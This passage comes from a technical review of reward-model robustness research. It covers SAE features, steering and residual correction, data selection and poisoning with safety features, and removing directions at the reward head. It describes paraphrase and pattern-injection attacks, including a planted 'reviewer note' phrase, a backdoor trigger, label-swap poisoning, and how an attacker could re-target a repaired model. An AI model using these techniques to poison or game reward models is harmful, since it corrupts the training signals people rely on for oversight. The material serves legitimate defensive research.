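The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 12 of each model and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of a response. For feature j, let

D_j = |f_j(x, y⁺) − f_j(x, y⁻)|

be the difference between the two responses. They define the feature as unstable if the average of D_j over many pairs changes by more than a chosen threshold when the pairs are attacked. Suppose a feature that detects warnings is inactive on both original responses, and has an activation of 3 on the better response after pattern injection. D_j rises from 0 to 3, so the feature is unstable.

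The definition doesn't involve the score, so a feature can be unstable even if the reward model ignores it. The definition can also miss an important feature, such as one that detects the trigger word. That word is in the prompt that both responses share, so the feature may be equally active for both, leaving D_j at 0.

A small classifier trained on these differences could tell attacked pairs from originals. For paraphrases of Skywork-V2-Llama's pairs, it was right 94.6 percent of the time with SAE features and 50.9 percent with ordinary hidden states. The researchers conclude that the SAE separates stable from unstable features, but two other explanations are possible.

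The classifier may have recognised GPT-4o's writing. The originals were human-labelled dialogues that GPT-4o hadn't changed, and the researchers don't describe testing the classifier on paraphrases that failed to reverse the ranking. When they used Claude to write new paraphrases, the classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5 percent, so it had probably learned something about GPT-4o's style.

The SAE applies a nonlinear function to each token before the researchers average across tokens, so a feature active on a single word still shows up in the result. Averaging the hidden states first can obscure that word's effect. The researchers also tried principal components, which have the same weakness because they are linear. A random encoder of the same size, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested in SARM, would show how much the learned features add.

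### Removing the features

The first of the two repairs, feature steering, resembles SteerRM. It ranks features by how much their average activation rises under attack and multiplies the activations of the top 200 by −0.001, almost zeroing them. It then replaces the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction. The ranking uses each response's activations separately, so it can find a trigger feature that the definition would miss.

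The second repair, residual correction, leaves the hidden state alone and adds a term to the score:

r_new = r + w·LayerNorm(f) + b,

where f is the list of averaged feature activations. The researchers trained w and b to restore the right ranking on attacked pairs and to stay near zero on the originals. This is in effect a second reward head trained on examples of the attack. It ablates nothing, so only feature steering tests whether removing features removes the weakness.

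The table gives the percentage of HH-RLHF pairs that each repaired model ranked correctly. Before the repair, each model ranked all of the original pairs correctly and none of the attacked pairs, because the researchers kept only pairs whose ranking the attack had reversed.

| Reward model | Attack | Steering, original | Steering, attacked | Correction, original | Correction, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
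| Skywork-V2-Llama | Paraphrase | 85.8 | 29.5 | 93.8 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama | Injection | 83.9 | 25.2 | 96.1 | 81.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen | Paraphrase | 76.8 | 44.0 | 93.5 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen | Injection | 74.8 | 60.5 | 93.9 | 95.2 |
| Beaver-7B | Paraphrase | 92.3 | 25.5 | 85.2 | 65.3 |
| Beaver-7B | Injection | 91.4 | 39.3 | 86.8 | 100.0 |
| Poisoned model | Paraphrase | 84.8 | 35.4 | 98.1 | 26.6 |
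| Poisoned model | Injection | 82.5 | 50.4 | 95.6 | 92.0 |
| Poisoned model | Backdoor | 95.6 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 21.3 |

Because accuracy starts at 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the attacked ones, almost any disturbance, even random noise, looks like a partial repair. The percentages for Skywork-V2-Llama under paraphrase are consistent with a test of 176 pairs in which steering corrected the model on 52 pairs in their attacked form and made it wrong on 25 in their original form.

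The researchers ran the control that SteerRM lacks. In the poisoned model, they removed 200 random features instead of the selected ones and kept everything else the same, including the reconstruction. On paraphrased pairs, removing random features restored 34.8 percent of the rankings and removing selected features restored 35.4 percent, a difference of apparently one pair. Steering's success against paraphrases in that model therefore did not depend on which features it removed. On pattern injection, removing random features restored 27.0 percent and removing selected ones restored 50.4 percent, so the choice of features accounts for about half of the effect.

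The backdoor result is far stronger. Removing the selected features restored 95.1 percent of the rankings, compared with 14.1 percent for random features, with almost the same accuracy on the original pairs. This is good evidence that the reversal depends on something in those 200 features. But the researchers chose the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so they had to know the trigger first, and someone who knows it could delete the word from every prompt instead. The method would be more useful if it could find the features without that knowledge, which the researchers list as future work.

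Residual correction did badly on the same backdoor, probably because a fixed set of weights can't reverse a ranking only when the trigger is present. If a trigger feature has the same activation for both responses, its weight adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't change their ranking. Steering can remove the trigger's signal before later layers act on it. On TruthfulQA, though, residual correction restored 91.5 percent of the rankings. The right answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from language models, so the correction may have learned to tell the two sources apart.

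Correction worked well against pattern injection. In the poisoned model, it restored 92.0 percent of the rankings using SAE features, 78.5 percent using principal components and 74.9 percent using ordinary hidden states. Most of the gain therefore comes from fitting the correction to the attack, and the SAE adds 13 to 17 points.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Feature steering caused the drop described earlier in Skywork-V2-Qwen's RewardBench 2 score, from 83.0 to 59.6 percent. Accuracy fell from 73.2 to 37.2 percent on mathematics and from 84.3 to 30.4 percent on handling ties, but rose slightly on safety, from 92.0 to 93.1 percent. Skywork-V2-Llama's overall score fell less, from 87.0 to 81.4 percent, but its accuracy on precise instructions fell from 61.2 to 40.0 percent.

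Reconstruction error is a likely cause of the damage. The researchers trained the SAEs only on HH-RLHF, so the SAEs probably reconstruct a mathematical solution much less accurately than a refusal. The control with random features can't confirm this, because the researchers ran it only on the poisoned model, which scored 41.8 percent on RewardBench 2 before steering and changed little under any version of steering. Running Skywork-V2-Qwen with the SAE reconstruction but no steering would show how much of the damage comes from steering the 200 features.

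Residual correction did little harm to the two Skywork models' accuracy on RewardBench 2, which fell by at most 1.3 points and in some cases rose slightly.

### Choosing training data with safety features

SAE features can also help select the data for a new reward model, which is the purpose of *SAFER*. The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety, then trained an SAE on each model's hidden states. If h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are feature i's total activations on preferred and rejected responses, its score is

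s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, for relevance to safety. The researchers kept 32 with the top rating. One responds to refusals to give illegal guidance, for instance, and another to insults.

The researchers used these features to give each comparison a safety score, which is high if the preferred response activates the "safe" features more, and the "unsafe" ones less, than the rejected response. To poison the data, they swapped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons. To clean the data, they deleted the lowest-scoring ones. Then they trained new reward models from the original Llama weights.

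Swapping the labels on the 0.5 percent of comparisons picked out by the features, about 500 in all, lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 92.3 to 83.1 percent. When the same number were swapped at random, accuracy was 93.2 percent. With 5 percent swapped, safety accuracy fell to 71.8 percent, while accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 91 percent. Choosing comparisons by the size of the reward gap instead lowered safety accuracy slightly less, to 77.7 percent, but cut chat accuracy to 57.5 percent. The 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The features are good at picking out the comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety.

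The evidence that they can improve a reward model is much weaker. Deleting the lowest-scoring 4 percent of comparisons raised safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 percent in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent in the larger one. But when the researchers tried 11 variants of the method on the smaller model, changing the layer, dictionary size and other settings, deleting 4 percent gave accuracies between 91.8 and 93.9 percent, and three variants did worse than deleting nothing. Much of the smaller model's 1.9-point gain could be due to chance, and the paper gives no error bars.

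Even the poisoning result is a different kind of evidence from an ablation. An ablation changes one part of a trained network and keeps its weights fixed, so a change in the score shows that the score depended on that part. *SAFER* uses the features to sort data and then trains another network, whose weights may all differ. A feature that detects the words "I cannot" could sort refusals from other responses perfectly even if it had no effect on the first reward model's score. Swapping the labels would still damage the second model, because its training data would now label unsafe answers as better. The experiment shows that the comparisons selected with these features matter for learning about safety, but not that the 32 features produce the score.

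Retraining can also succeed where ablation would fail, because a network trained on better data can learn to separate a bias from a useful signal. But the network can relearn the bias through other features, so anyone who retrains a model has to test it again from the beginning.

*SAFER* tests one feature directly, by multiplying a feature connected with refusals and ethical standards by 5 in the trained reward model. The scores of preferred responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 points in 20 chat comparisons. The reward model therefore uses this feature, at least when it is amplified. The paper reports the effect on a rejected response for only one comparison, where the score didn't change.

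### Could an attacker find another feature?

None of these studies attacked a reward model again after editing it. Riggs wrote his exploits for the original model, and SteerRM's tests used responses that already existed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* came closest, by testing its repairs to Skywork-V2-Llama on forms of attack that hadn't been used to fit them. For pattern injection, these attacks used phrases with a different vocabulary, such as "[Reviewer note] Verified as accurate". Residual correction restored 68.7 percent of the rankings that these phrases had reversed, compared with 81.3 percent for the phrases used in fitting. Steering restored 30.7 percent, slightly more than it had for the phrases used in fitting. For the paraphrases that Claude wrote, both repairs restored only 17.8 percent.

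These results show that the repairs aren't tied to particular phrases. But the researchers built the new attacks to fool the unedited model. Someone attacking the repaired model would follow its gradients towards whatever features still affect the score. They could use the same paraphrasing procedure, because the SAE and the correction are both differentiable almost everywhere.

An attacker using paraphrases may not need a new feature. The original attack reversed 41 percent of Skywork-V2-Llama's correct rankings, and steering restored less than a third of those. Reusing the same paraphrases would therefore still reverse about 29 percent, and a new search could start from there. With residual correction, the old phrases would reverse about 7 percent of correct rankings instead of 36 percent, but how long that protection would last is unknown. Riggs found that a penalty on web addresses remained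 after he ablated five features, which suggests that one weakness can affect the score in many ways.

Backdoors are different because the attacker has to plant them during training. After a repair removes the features behind one trigger, the attacker can't add another to the finished model. But they could have planted several beforehand, and examples of one trigger may not reveal the features behind the others.

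A direct test would require fairly few resources. The researchers could run the paraphrasing procedure against the repaired Skywork-V2-Llama, with the same limit of 15 rounds, and compare the share of correct rankings it reverses to the original 41 percent. People would also need to check that the better response was still better, since a longer search gives GPT-4o more chances to change the meaning.

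## Does removing a direction at the reward head reduce spurious reward?

CIRM and SteerRM change activations partway through a reward model, so later layers can react in unintended ways. Editing at the reward head avoids this because no layers come after it. In 2026, Fein and colleagues removed directions from the last hidden state, in work presented at ICML. In June of that year, Liu, Bo and colleagues published HARVE, which removes directions from the reward head's weights. The two edits have the same effect on the score. They greatly reduced some biases, but the directions they removed often carried useful information too, most clearly for agreement with the user.

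### One edit, written two ways

Let p be a direction of length one and α the strength of the removal. Removing p from the hidden state gives the score

w_r·(h − α(p·h)p) = w_r·h − α(p·h)(w_r·p).

Removing p from the weights gives

(w_r − α(w_r·p)p)·h = w_r·h − α(w_r·p)(p·h).

The right-hand sides are equal for every h and every α. The same holds for several directions at once, provided they are at right angles to one another. (Here h has to be the vector that the head actually reads, after the final normalisation.)

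Neither edit can switch off a circuit earlier in the network. If a neuron in layer 3 detects bold text and a later layer turns this into a signal for "well organised", both keep doing so after the edit, and only the weight the head gives the result changes.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, the first for confident tone and the second for accuracy, and w_r = (3, 1). A good answer has state (1, 2) and scores 3 + 2 = 5. A hacked answer, more confident and less accurate, has state (2, 0) and scores 6.

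The difference between the two states is (1, −2), so p = (1, −2)/√5. The part of w_r along p is (0.2, −0.4). Subtracting all of it leaves (2.8, 1.4), and both answers then score 5.6. If we edit the states instead, both become (1.6, 0.8), which the original head also scores at 5.6. If we edit the head with a strength of 1.25, the weights become (2.75, 1.5), and the good answer scores 5.75 while the other scores 5.5.

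But each unit of tone still adds 2.8 points after full removal, compared with 3 before. The edit fixed this pair mainly by raising the weight on accuracy from 1 to 1.4, and a confident answer would still score higher than an equally accurate plain one. If the two answers had differed only in tone, p would have been (1, 0), and full removal would have left the weights (0, 1), which give tone no weight. Most of Fein and colleagues' pairs are designed to isolate one feature in this way. HARVE's pairs compare good answers with flawed ones, as in the example.

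If p is the average difference between two groups of responses, scaled to length one, the edit multiplies the average score gap between those groups by 1 − α. Full removal (α = 1) therefore closes the average gap on those responses whatever they contain, so we only learn something from the effect on other responses.

### Length

Fein and colleagues computed each direction as a difference of means, as Nadaf did for his six concepts. They tested five reward models. Three were newer Skywork models, including Skywork-V2-Llama, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking. The other two were AllenAI-Llama, a strong model from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeBERTa, an older model from 2023.

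To test for length bias, they compared the correct solutions to school mathematics problems described earlier, both concise and lengthened, with a wrong solution of ordinary length. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is concise or long. The table gives accuracy before and after fully removing the length direction.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise (%) | Correct answer long (%) | Concise minus long |
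|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | −34.2 → −0.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 13.9 → 3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 25.0 → 6.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 7.5 → 5.5 |

The four newer models were biased against long answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers had curated to stop reward models from favouring length. Removing the direction made three of these models much more accurate on long answers, with almost no loss of accuracy on concise ones. In AllenAI-Llama, for instance, the share of long correct answers ranked above the wrong one rose by 19 percentage points. The change in Skywork-V2-Llama was too small to be statistically significant.

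The result was less encouraging for DeBERTa. The edit removed its bias toward length, but the model then did slightly worse than guessing. It had looked competent on long answers only because of that bias, and it had no underlying ability to judge mathematics.

The researchers then took the same direction, built only from mathematics, and applied it to the varied prompts in RewardBench 2. DeBERTa's correlation between reward and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. This is a real success at transferring the edit to new material. In the newer models, though, the correlation rose: from 0.267 to 0.305 in Skywork-V2-Llama, and from 0.369 to 0.441 in AllenAI-Llama. (The confidence interval printed for Skywork-V2-Llama's new value runs from 0.256 to 0.298 and doesn't contain 0.305, so at least one of these figures is a misprint.)

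Fein and colleagues expected the rise because the edit removes a penalty on long answers, but they had measured that penalty on mathematics. On RewardBench 2, the newer models already gave higher scores to longer responses on average, and the edit strengthened this tendency. This doesn't prove the edit did harm, since longer responses may often deserve higher scores. But it does show that a single set of weights can't remove a penalty on mathematics and leave other prompts alone unless the hidden states for the two differ along p.

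The length direction also carried over to choosing among 64 responses in best-of-N sampling, when the researchers fitted new directions to that setting.

### Hedging

A reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then the same answer with a hedge, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. Fein and colleagues tested this ordering on four sets of questions by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. They built the direction from pairs that differed only in the hedge.

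Before the edit, the reward models strongly preferred direct answers, right or wrong. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. Removing the direction reduced this drop to less than 2 points in every model, and in two of them accuracy was slightly higher with the hedge than without it.

We would expect much of this from the algebra, because the edit sets the average gap between hedged and direct answers to zero on the examples used to build the direction. We are more interested in which hedged answers the edited model prefers. The next table shows how often Skywork-V2-Llama scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version, separating questions the model ranks correctly without any hedging from those it gets wrong.

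| Question set | Model right without hedging (%) | Model wrong without hedging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K-MC) | 100.0 → 59.9 | 100.0 → 50.8 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 99.7 → 65.4 | 98.6 → 33.7 |
| Factual questions (PlausibleQA) | 98.8 → 74.3 | 87.2 → 23.1 |
| Mixed tasks (BigBench) | 93.1 → 58.6 | 91.4 → 47.3 |

After the edit, the model tends to score direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions it can answer, and lower on questions it can't. On factual questions the difference is 51 points. The original scores contained this information, but a large bonus for sounding direct hid it. This is the best result in the paper, because removing the average gap between direct and hedged answers wouldn't by itself make the scores depend on whether the model can answer the question.

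The drawback is that the edited model now prefers the hedged version of a correct answer on 26 to 41 percent of the questions it gets right, when it should prefer the direct version under the ordering above. On mathematics, the preference hardly depends on whether the model is right.

Removing the direction also changed which response came first in 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons across the five models. GPT-5.1 rated each response from 1 to 10 for how much uncertainty it expressed, without being told which one the edited model preferred. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the others 2.40. On ordinary prompts, the edit therefore shifts choices toward responses that express more uncertainty, as intended, but the ratings don't measure whether the new choices were better.

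### Stated confidence, and how much to remove

In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to the answers and recorded which label earned the highest score. In a well-calibrated reward model, the top-scoring label should express more confidence when the model has the right answer. The table gives the correlation between the label's confidence and correctness for several strengths of removal.

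| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Fully removing the direction doubled the correlation in both Qwen models but cut it by more than half in both Llama models, which had started with better calibration. Fein and colleagues suggest that the label already tracked real confidence in the Llama models, so removing its direction discarded information. Removing the direction at half strength was safer but barely helped Skywork-V2-Llama.

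A strength of 1.5 ruined calibration in all four newer models, probably because the edit then reverses the original preference. A model that always favours "low" is as uninformative about whether the answer is right as one that always favours "high". A developer would therefore have to tune the strength for each model, and a strength above 1 looks risky.

### Position

Reward models can also favour an answer because of where it appears in a list of options. Fein and colleagues placed the correct answer at each of four positions and measured how much accuracy varied. On school mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 points for the other models.

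Removing the position directions cut DeBERTa's figure to 4.3, but the benefit was much smaller in the newer models. The figure fell from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI-Llama and from 7.8 to 6.4 for Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B, and rose from 7.6 to 7.7 for Skywork-V2-Llama. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, Skywork-V2-Llama's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. The edit reduced that gap to 19.1 points. The DeBERTa result is therefore the main evidence for the claim that simple edits correct position bias.

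### Accuracy survives, but the reward gaps shrink

An edit at the reward head could damage the model's other judgments, so Fein and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. The five models averaged 70.1 percent before any edit and between 69.3 and 70.1 percent after removal of the length, position or uncertainty direction. Removing several kinds of direction together gave 69.3 percent. (Averaging the results for individual models gives slightly different figures for the edited versions, from 69.2 to 69.8.)

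The researchers call the edited models "non-inferior" to the originals, meaning that a statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more. They chose 5 points because that is roughly the gap between first and fifth place in the public ranking. This margin is generous for a repair that is supposed to preserve general quality, and it makes the test uninformative for DeBERTa. Most RewardBench 2 questions offer four responses, so guessing would score about 25 percent. DeBERTa scored 26.4 before editing, so it could have fallen to chance and still passed. It scored 24.2 after the length edit.

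For the other models, the losses are more reassuring than the test. The largest loss from removing a single kind of direction was 1.9 points, for the length direction in AllenAI-Llama. Skywork-V2-Llama never lost more than half a point, even when the directions were removed together.

Removing the uncertainty direction changed the size of the scores much more than their order. In one of the Skywork models, it reduced the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.22 points to 5.23. Yet accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points in any of the three Skywork models.

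Fein and colleagues interpret narrower gaps as a sign that the edits removed spurious reward, but removing spurious reward seems unlikely to explain a fall of three quarters. Few responses in a general benchmark differ mainly in whether they begin with a hedge, so the direction probably captures something broader, such as how good an answer seems overall. The model could stay accurate without it because other directions carry the same information.

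The narrower gaps would matter in reinforcement learning, because the optimal policy depends on the size of each gap relative to β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Dividing the gaps by almost four has about the same effect as making β four times larger, so the policy would learn less from good and bad rewards alike. A comparison of the edited and original reward models in training would need rescaled scores, because otherwise the policy might hack the reward less only because it learned less overall.

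### Why agreement with the user resists removal

Fein and colleagues had much less success with sycophancy, which they studied in the narrow sense of agreeing with an answer the user suggests. They added "I think the answer is" and a suggestion to each question, then checked which answer the reward model scored highest. All five models were swayed, following wrong suggestions on 24 percent (Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B) to 63 percent (DeBERTa) of the questions they answered correctly without a suggestion.

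The removed direction was the average difference between answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't. Across the five models and four sets of questions, removing it lowered average agreement with wrong suggestions from 44.0 to 38.4 percent. But on questions that the reward model got wrong unaided, agreement with correct suggestions fell from 51.1 to 27.0 percent, a drop more than four times as large.

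Individual results varied widely. On BigBench, the edit reduced how often Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, but it also reduced how often the model followed correct ones from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. AllenAI-Llama got worse on both measures in mathematics. Its rate of following wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent, and its rate of following correct ones fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

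Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a "high-complexity" bias, entangled with useful signals, whereas length, hedging and position are simple enough for a linear edit. The results clearly support the claim about entanglement. When a reward model can't determine the answer, a user's suggestion is often good evidence, but a fixed weight on agreement is the same whether the suggestion is correct or wrong.

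Agreement itself may still have a simple representation. The researchers tried to test this with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to separate two groups of hidden states, removes the direction it used, and trains another. They report the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

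Removing one direction lowered Skywork-V2-Llama's AUC for length from 0.999 to 0.587, so that direction held most of the linear information about length. The same model's AUC for sycophancy was only 0.613 before any removal, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The length test separates long answers from short ones, while the sycophancy test separates agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one. A comparable sycophancy test would separate agreement from disagreement, and one direction might well be enough for that. The low AUC means that the last hidden state doesn't clearly encode, in linear form, whether the suggestion being agreed with is correct. This is the more serious problem for a repair at the reward head, because the head can only use what the hidden state contains.

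The other bias that Fein and colleagues call complex is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. They measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.37 between the rewards from Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

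They say that a simple linear correction can't work for style, but they don't report trying one. Their classifier test suggests otherwise, since removing one direction lowered the AUC for style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, similar to the result for length. Style may resist removal in practice, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for sycophancy.

### HARVE and RewardHackBench

HARVE starts from examples of reward hacking instead of a named feature. Liu, Bo and colleagues assembled RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of a good response and a hacked one. Of these, 784 pairs use the legal and compliance answers described earlier, in which GPT-5-mini inserted one of eight kinds of flaw. The other 419 come from an existing benchmark and cover five more kinds of flaw, such as fluent answers to a slightly different question.

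The eight reward models tested had between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters. Their average accuracy ranged from 67.5 to 84.1 percent, but every model had at least one serious weakness. The worst was in a 3-billion-parameter GRM model, which scored the good response above the hacked one in only 21 percent of pairs where the hacked response had its caveats removed.

To repair a reward model, the researchers first select the three or four kinds of professional flaw that it handles worst on a training set of 157 pairs. For each kind, they keep only the pairs that fooled the model, meaning that the hacked response scored higher. They average the hidden-state differences, hacked minus good, and scale the result to length one. Then they remove the space spanned by all these directions from the reward head:

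w_new = w_r − αPw_r,

where P projects a vector onto that space. They choose α on separate data. The edit involves no training and adds nothing to the cost of scoring, because the result is just another set of weights.

The directions come from very few fooled pairs, nine on average and only three for several of them. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, an average of three differences contains a lot that is specific to those three answers.

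Liu, Bo and colleagues argue that keeping only the fooled pairs isolates what the reward model actually rewards. As evidence, they report that the average cosine between the direction and w_r rose from −0.05 with all pairs to 0.24 with fooled pairs only. But the selection itself makes the cosine positive. A pair fools the model precisely when the hidden-state difference has a positive dot product with w_r, so the average of those differences must have one too. Random noise would also give a positive cosine if the researchers kept only the noise that raised the score.

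### What HARVE achieved

The next table shows the strength chosen for each model and that model's accuracy before and after the edit. "Target" covers new pairs with the flaws used to build the directions, and "other" covers the remaining flaws. The last column is the average over five areas of RM-Bench's Hard split.

| Reward model | Strength α | Target (%) | Other (%) | RM-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
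| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
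| Skywork 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

The paper's text doesn't match these results. It gives an average gain of 21.1 points on the target flaws, while the rows average 24.0. It also reports gains on the other flaws in all eight models, but the rows show losses of 0.4 to 1.9 points in three of them. The rows are probably more reliable because they are more detailed.

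The gains on the target flaws are large and consistent, but for each of these flaws GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked versions in both the training and the test pairs. The directions may partly capture how GPT-5-mini rewrites an attorney's answer, which would help only on new pairs from the same source. The average gain on the other flaws was only 1 point. In the category where a fluent answer hides a substantive error, accuracy fell in four models, rose in three and stayed the same in one.

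RM-Bench is a better test of whether the repair generalises, because its responses come from a different source. Accuracy on its Hard split rose by 5.3 points on average. Much of this came from RM-Mistral, which gained nearly 21 points, while the other seven models gained an average of 3.1.

Liu, Bo and colleagues report results only for RM-Bench's Hard split, where a reward model can gain by penalising elaborate style even when that style is harmless. SteerRM and the length penalty both raised accuracy on Hard but lowered it on Easy, and we don't know whether HARVE also lowered Easy accuracy. On FsfairX, Shinoda and colleagues' length penalty raised Hard accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with 3.9 for HARVE. Liu, Bo and colleagues also took RM-Bench into account when they chose α, so it isn't an entirely independent test.

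Accuracy fell in some areas. GRM's accuracy on hard chat questions rose from 31.8 to 64.3 percent, but its accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2 to 28.9 percent. Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B's accuracy rose 23.5 points on chat and fell 7 points on code.

HARVE beat fine-tuning on a mixture of the same 157 pairs and ordinary preference data, scoring 16.6 points higher on the target flaws, on average, than the better version of fine-tuning. That version froze the reward head and trained on 942 pairs for three passes at a low learning rate, making fewer than 180 small updates. In several models it hardly changed the scores. A stronger comparison would train only the reward head on the 157 pairs, since that is the only part HARVE changes.

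### Removing a direction or penalising it

Every strength α in the table is above 1, so HARVE reverses the directions' effect on reward as well as removing the original effect. After the edit, the reward head's weight along each direction is 1 − α times its original value. If a direction originally added 1 point of reward per unit, it subtracts 0.1 points at α = 1.10 and 1.5 points at α = 2.50, the strength chosen for RM-Mistral.

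The algebra explains why the search settled on such values. At α = 1, the fooled training pairs end up tied on average, as in the example with two scores of 5.6. RewardHackBench counts a tie as an error, and a small random difference would put the hacked response ahead about half the time. A strength above 1 puts the good response ahead on average, but it also penalizes any honest response that lies along the same direction. Fein and colleagues' calibration results show how harmful an excessive strength can be.

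The best evidence for how much of the gain comes from removal alone is an experiment that Liu, Bo and colleagues designed for another purpose. They compared removing the full hacking directions with removing two parts of them separately. Removing the full directions raised accuracy on the target flaws by 16.7 points on average, and the gain was smaller than in the main results for all eight models. The paper doesn't state the strength they used, although its description of "removing" the directions suggests 1. If the strength was 1, removal accounts for roughly 17 of the 24 points gained in the main results, and the added penalty accounts for the other 7.

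The researchers split each hacking direction into a style part, which lies along a style direction, and a residual at right angles to it. To find the style direction, they took only the good responses and subtracted the average hidden state of the shortest quarter from that of the longest quarter. The hacking directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with this style direction.

Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the target flaws by 0.8 points on average, and removing only the residual parts raised it by 5.3. Removing the full directions raised it by 16.7, much more than the two effects combined, so Liu, Bo and colleagues call the result "super-additive" and conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that interact.

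A linear reward head doesn't allow such an interaction. The score is a weighted sum of coordinates, so on the average fooled pair, the changes from removing the style direction and the residual parts separately add up exactly to the change from removing the full directions. The number of pairs ranked correctly doesn't add up in this way. Suppose a hacked response leads by 1 point, of which 0.6 comes from style and 0.4 from the residual. Removing either part alone leaves the hacked response ahead. Removing both closes the lead, and a slight difference in the good response's favour is then enough to correct the pair. Accuracy can therefore jump when both parts are removed, even if they are unrelated.

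The style direction also helps some models tell good answers from bad ones. The researchers built it from length, the best-known source of spurious reward, but removing it from the smaller InternLM2 model lowered accuracy by 15.4 points on the target flaws and by 11.2 points on the others.

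## Do these experiments identify circuits?

None of the studies described so far identified a circuit in the strict sense. Each found neurons, features or directions and showed that changing them changed the scores, but none traced how these parts pass information to one another. A repair can work without that knowledge, as some of the edits at the reward head did. But when a repair fails, a researcher who doesn't know the circuit can't tell whether the bias reached the score by another route or the edit changed the wrong part.

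### What a circuit claim requires

Suppose a reward model scores a long answer 2 points higher than a short answer with the same content, and a researcher claims that a particular circuit, or set of components and connections, produces this bonus. By the earlier standards, ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve the bonus (faithfulness), ablating the circuit should remove it (completeness), every part of the circuit should be necessary (minimality), and other score gaps should stay about the same (specificity). The bonus should also depend on the information that each connection carries.

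Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that faithfulness, completeness and minimality are established criteria in research on language models. Specificity matters more for a repair than for an explanation, because a part may belong in the circuit but still be bad to remove if it also helps the model recognise correct answers.

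A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Suppose attention head A adds 2 points to long answers, and head B adds the same 2 points only when A is inactive. If we ablate everything except A, the bonus is still 2 points, so A alone is a faithful circuit with no unnecessary parts. But if we ablate only A, B adds the 2 points instead and the bonus doesn't change. Such backup components produce the Hydra effect in language models. A might be enough to explain the score, but removing the bonus requires ablating B as well.

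Path patching is one way to test a connection, and *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to pairs of attention heads. For a length bonus, a researcher would first run the network on the long answer, with an early head's output replaced by its value on the short answer, and record a later neuron's activation. The researcher would then run the long answer again, setting only that neuron to the recorded value. If the score falls from 6 to 5.1, then 0.9 points of the bonus depend on the head's effect on the neuron, either directly or through the layers between them.

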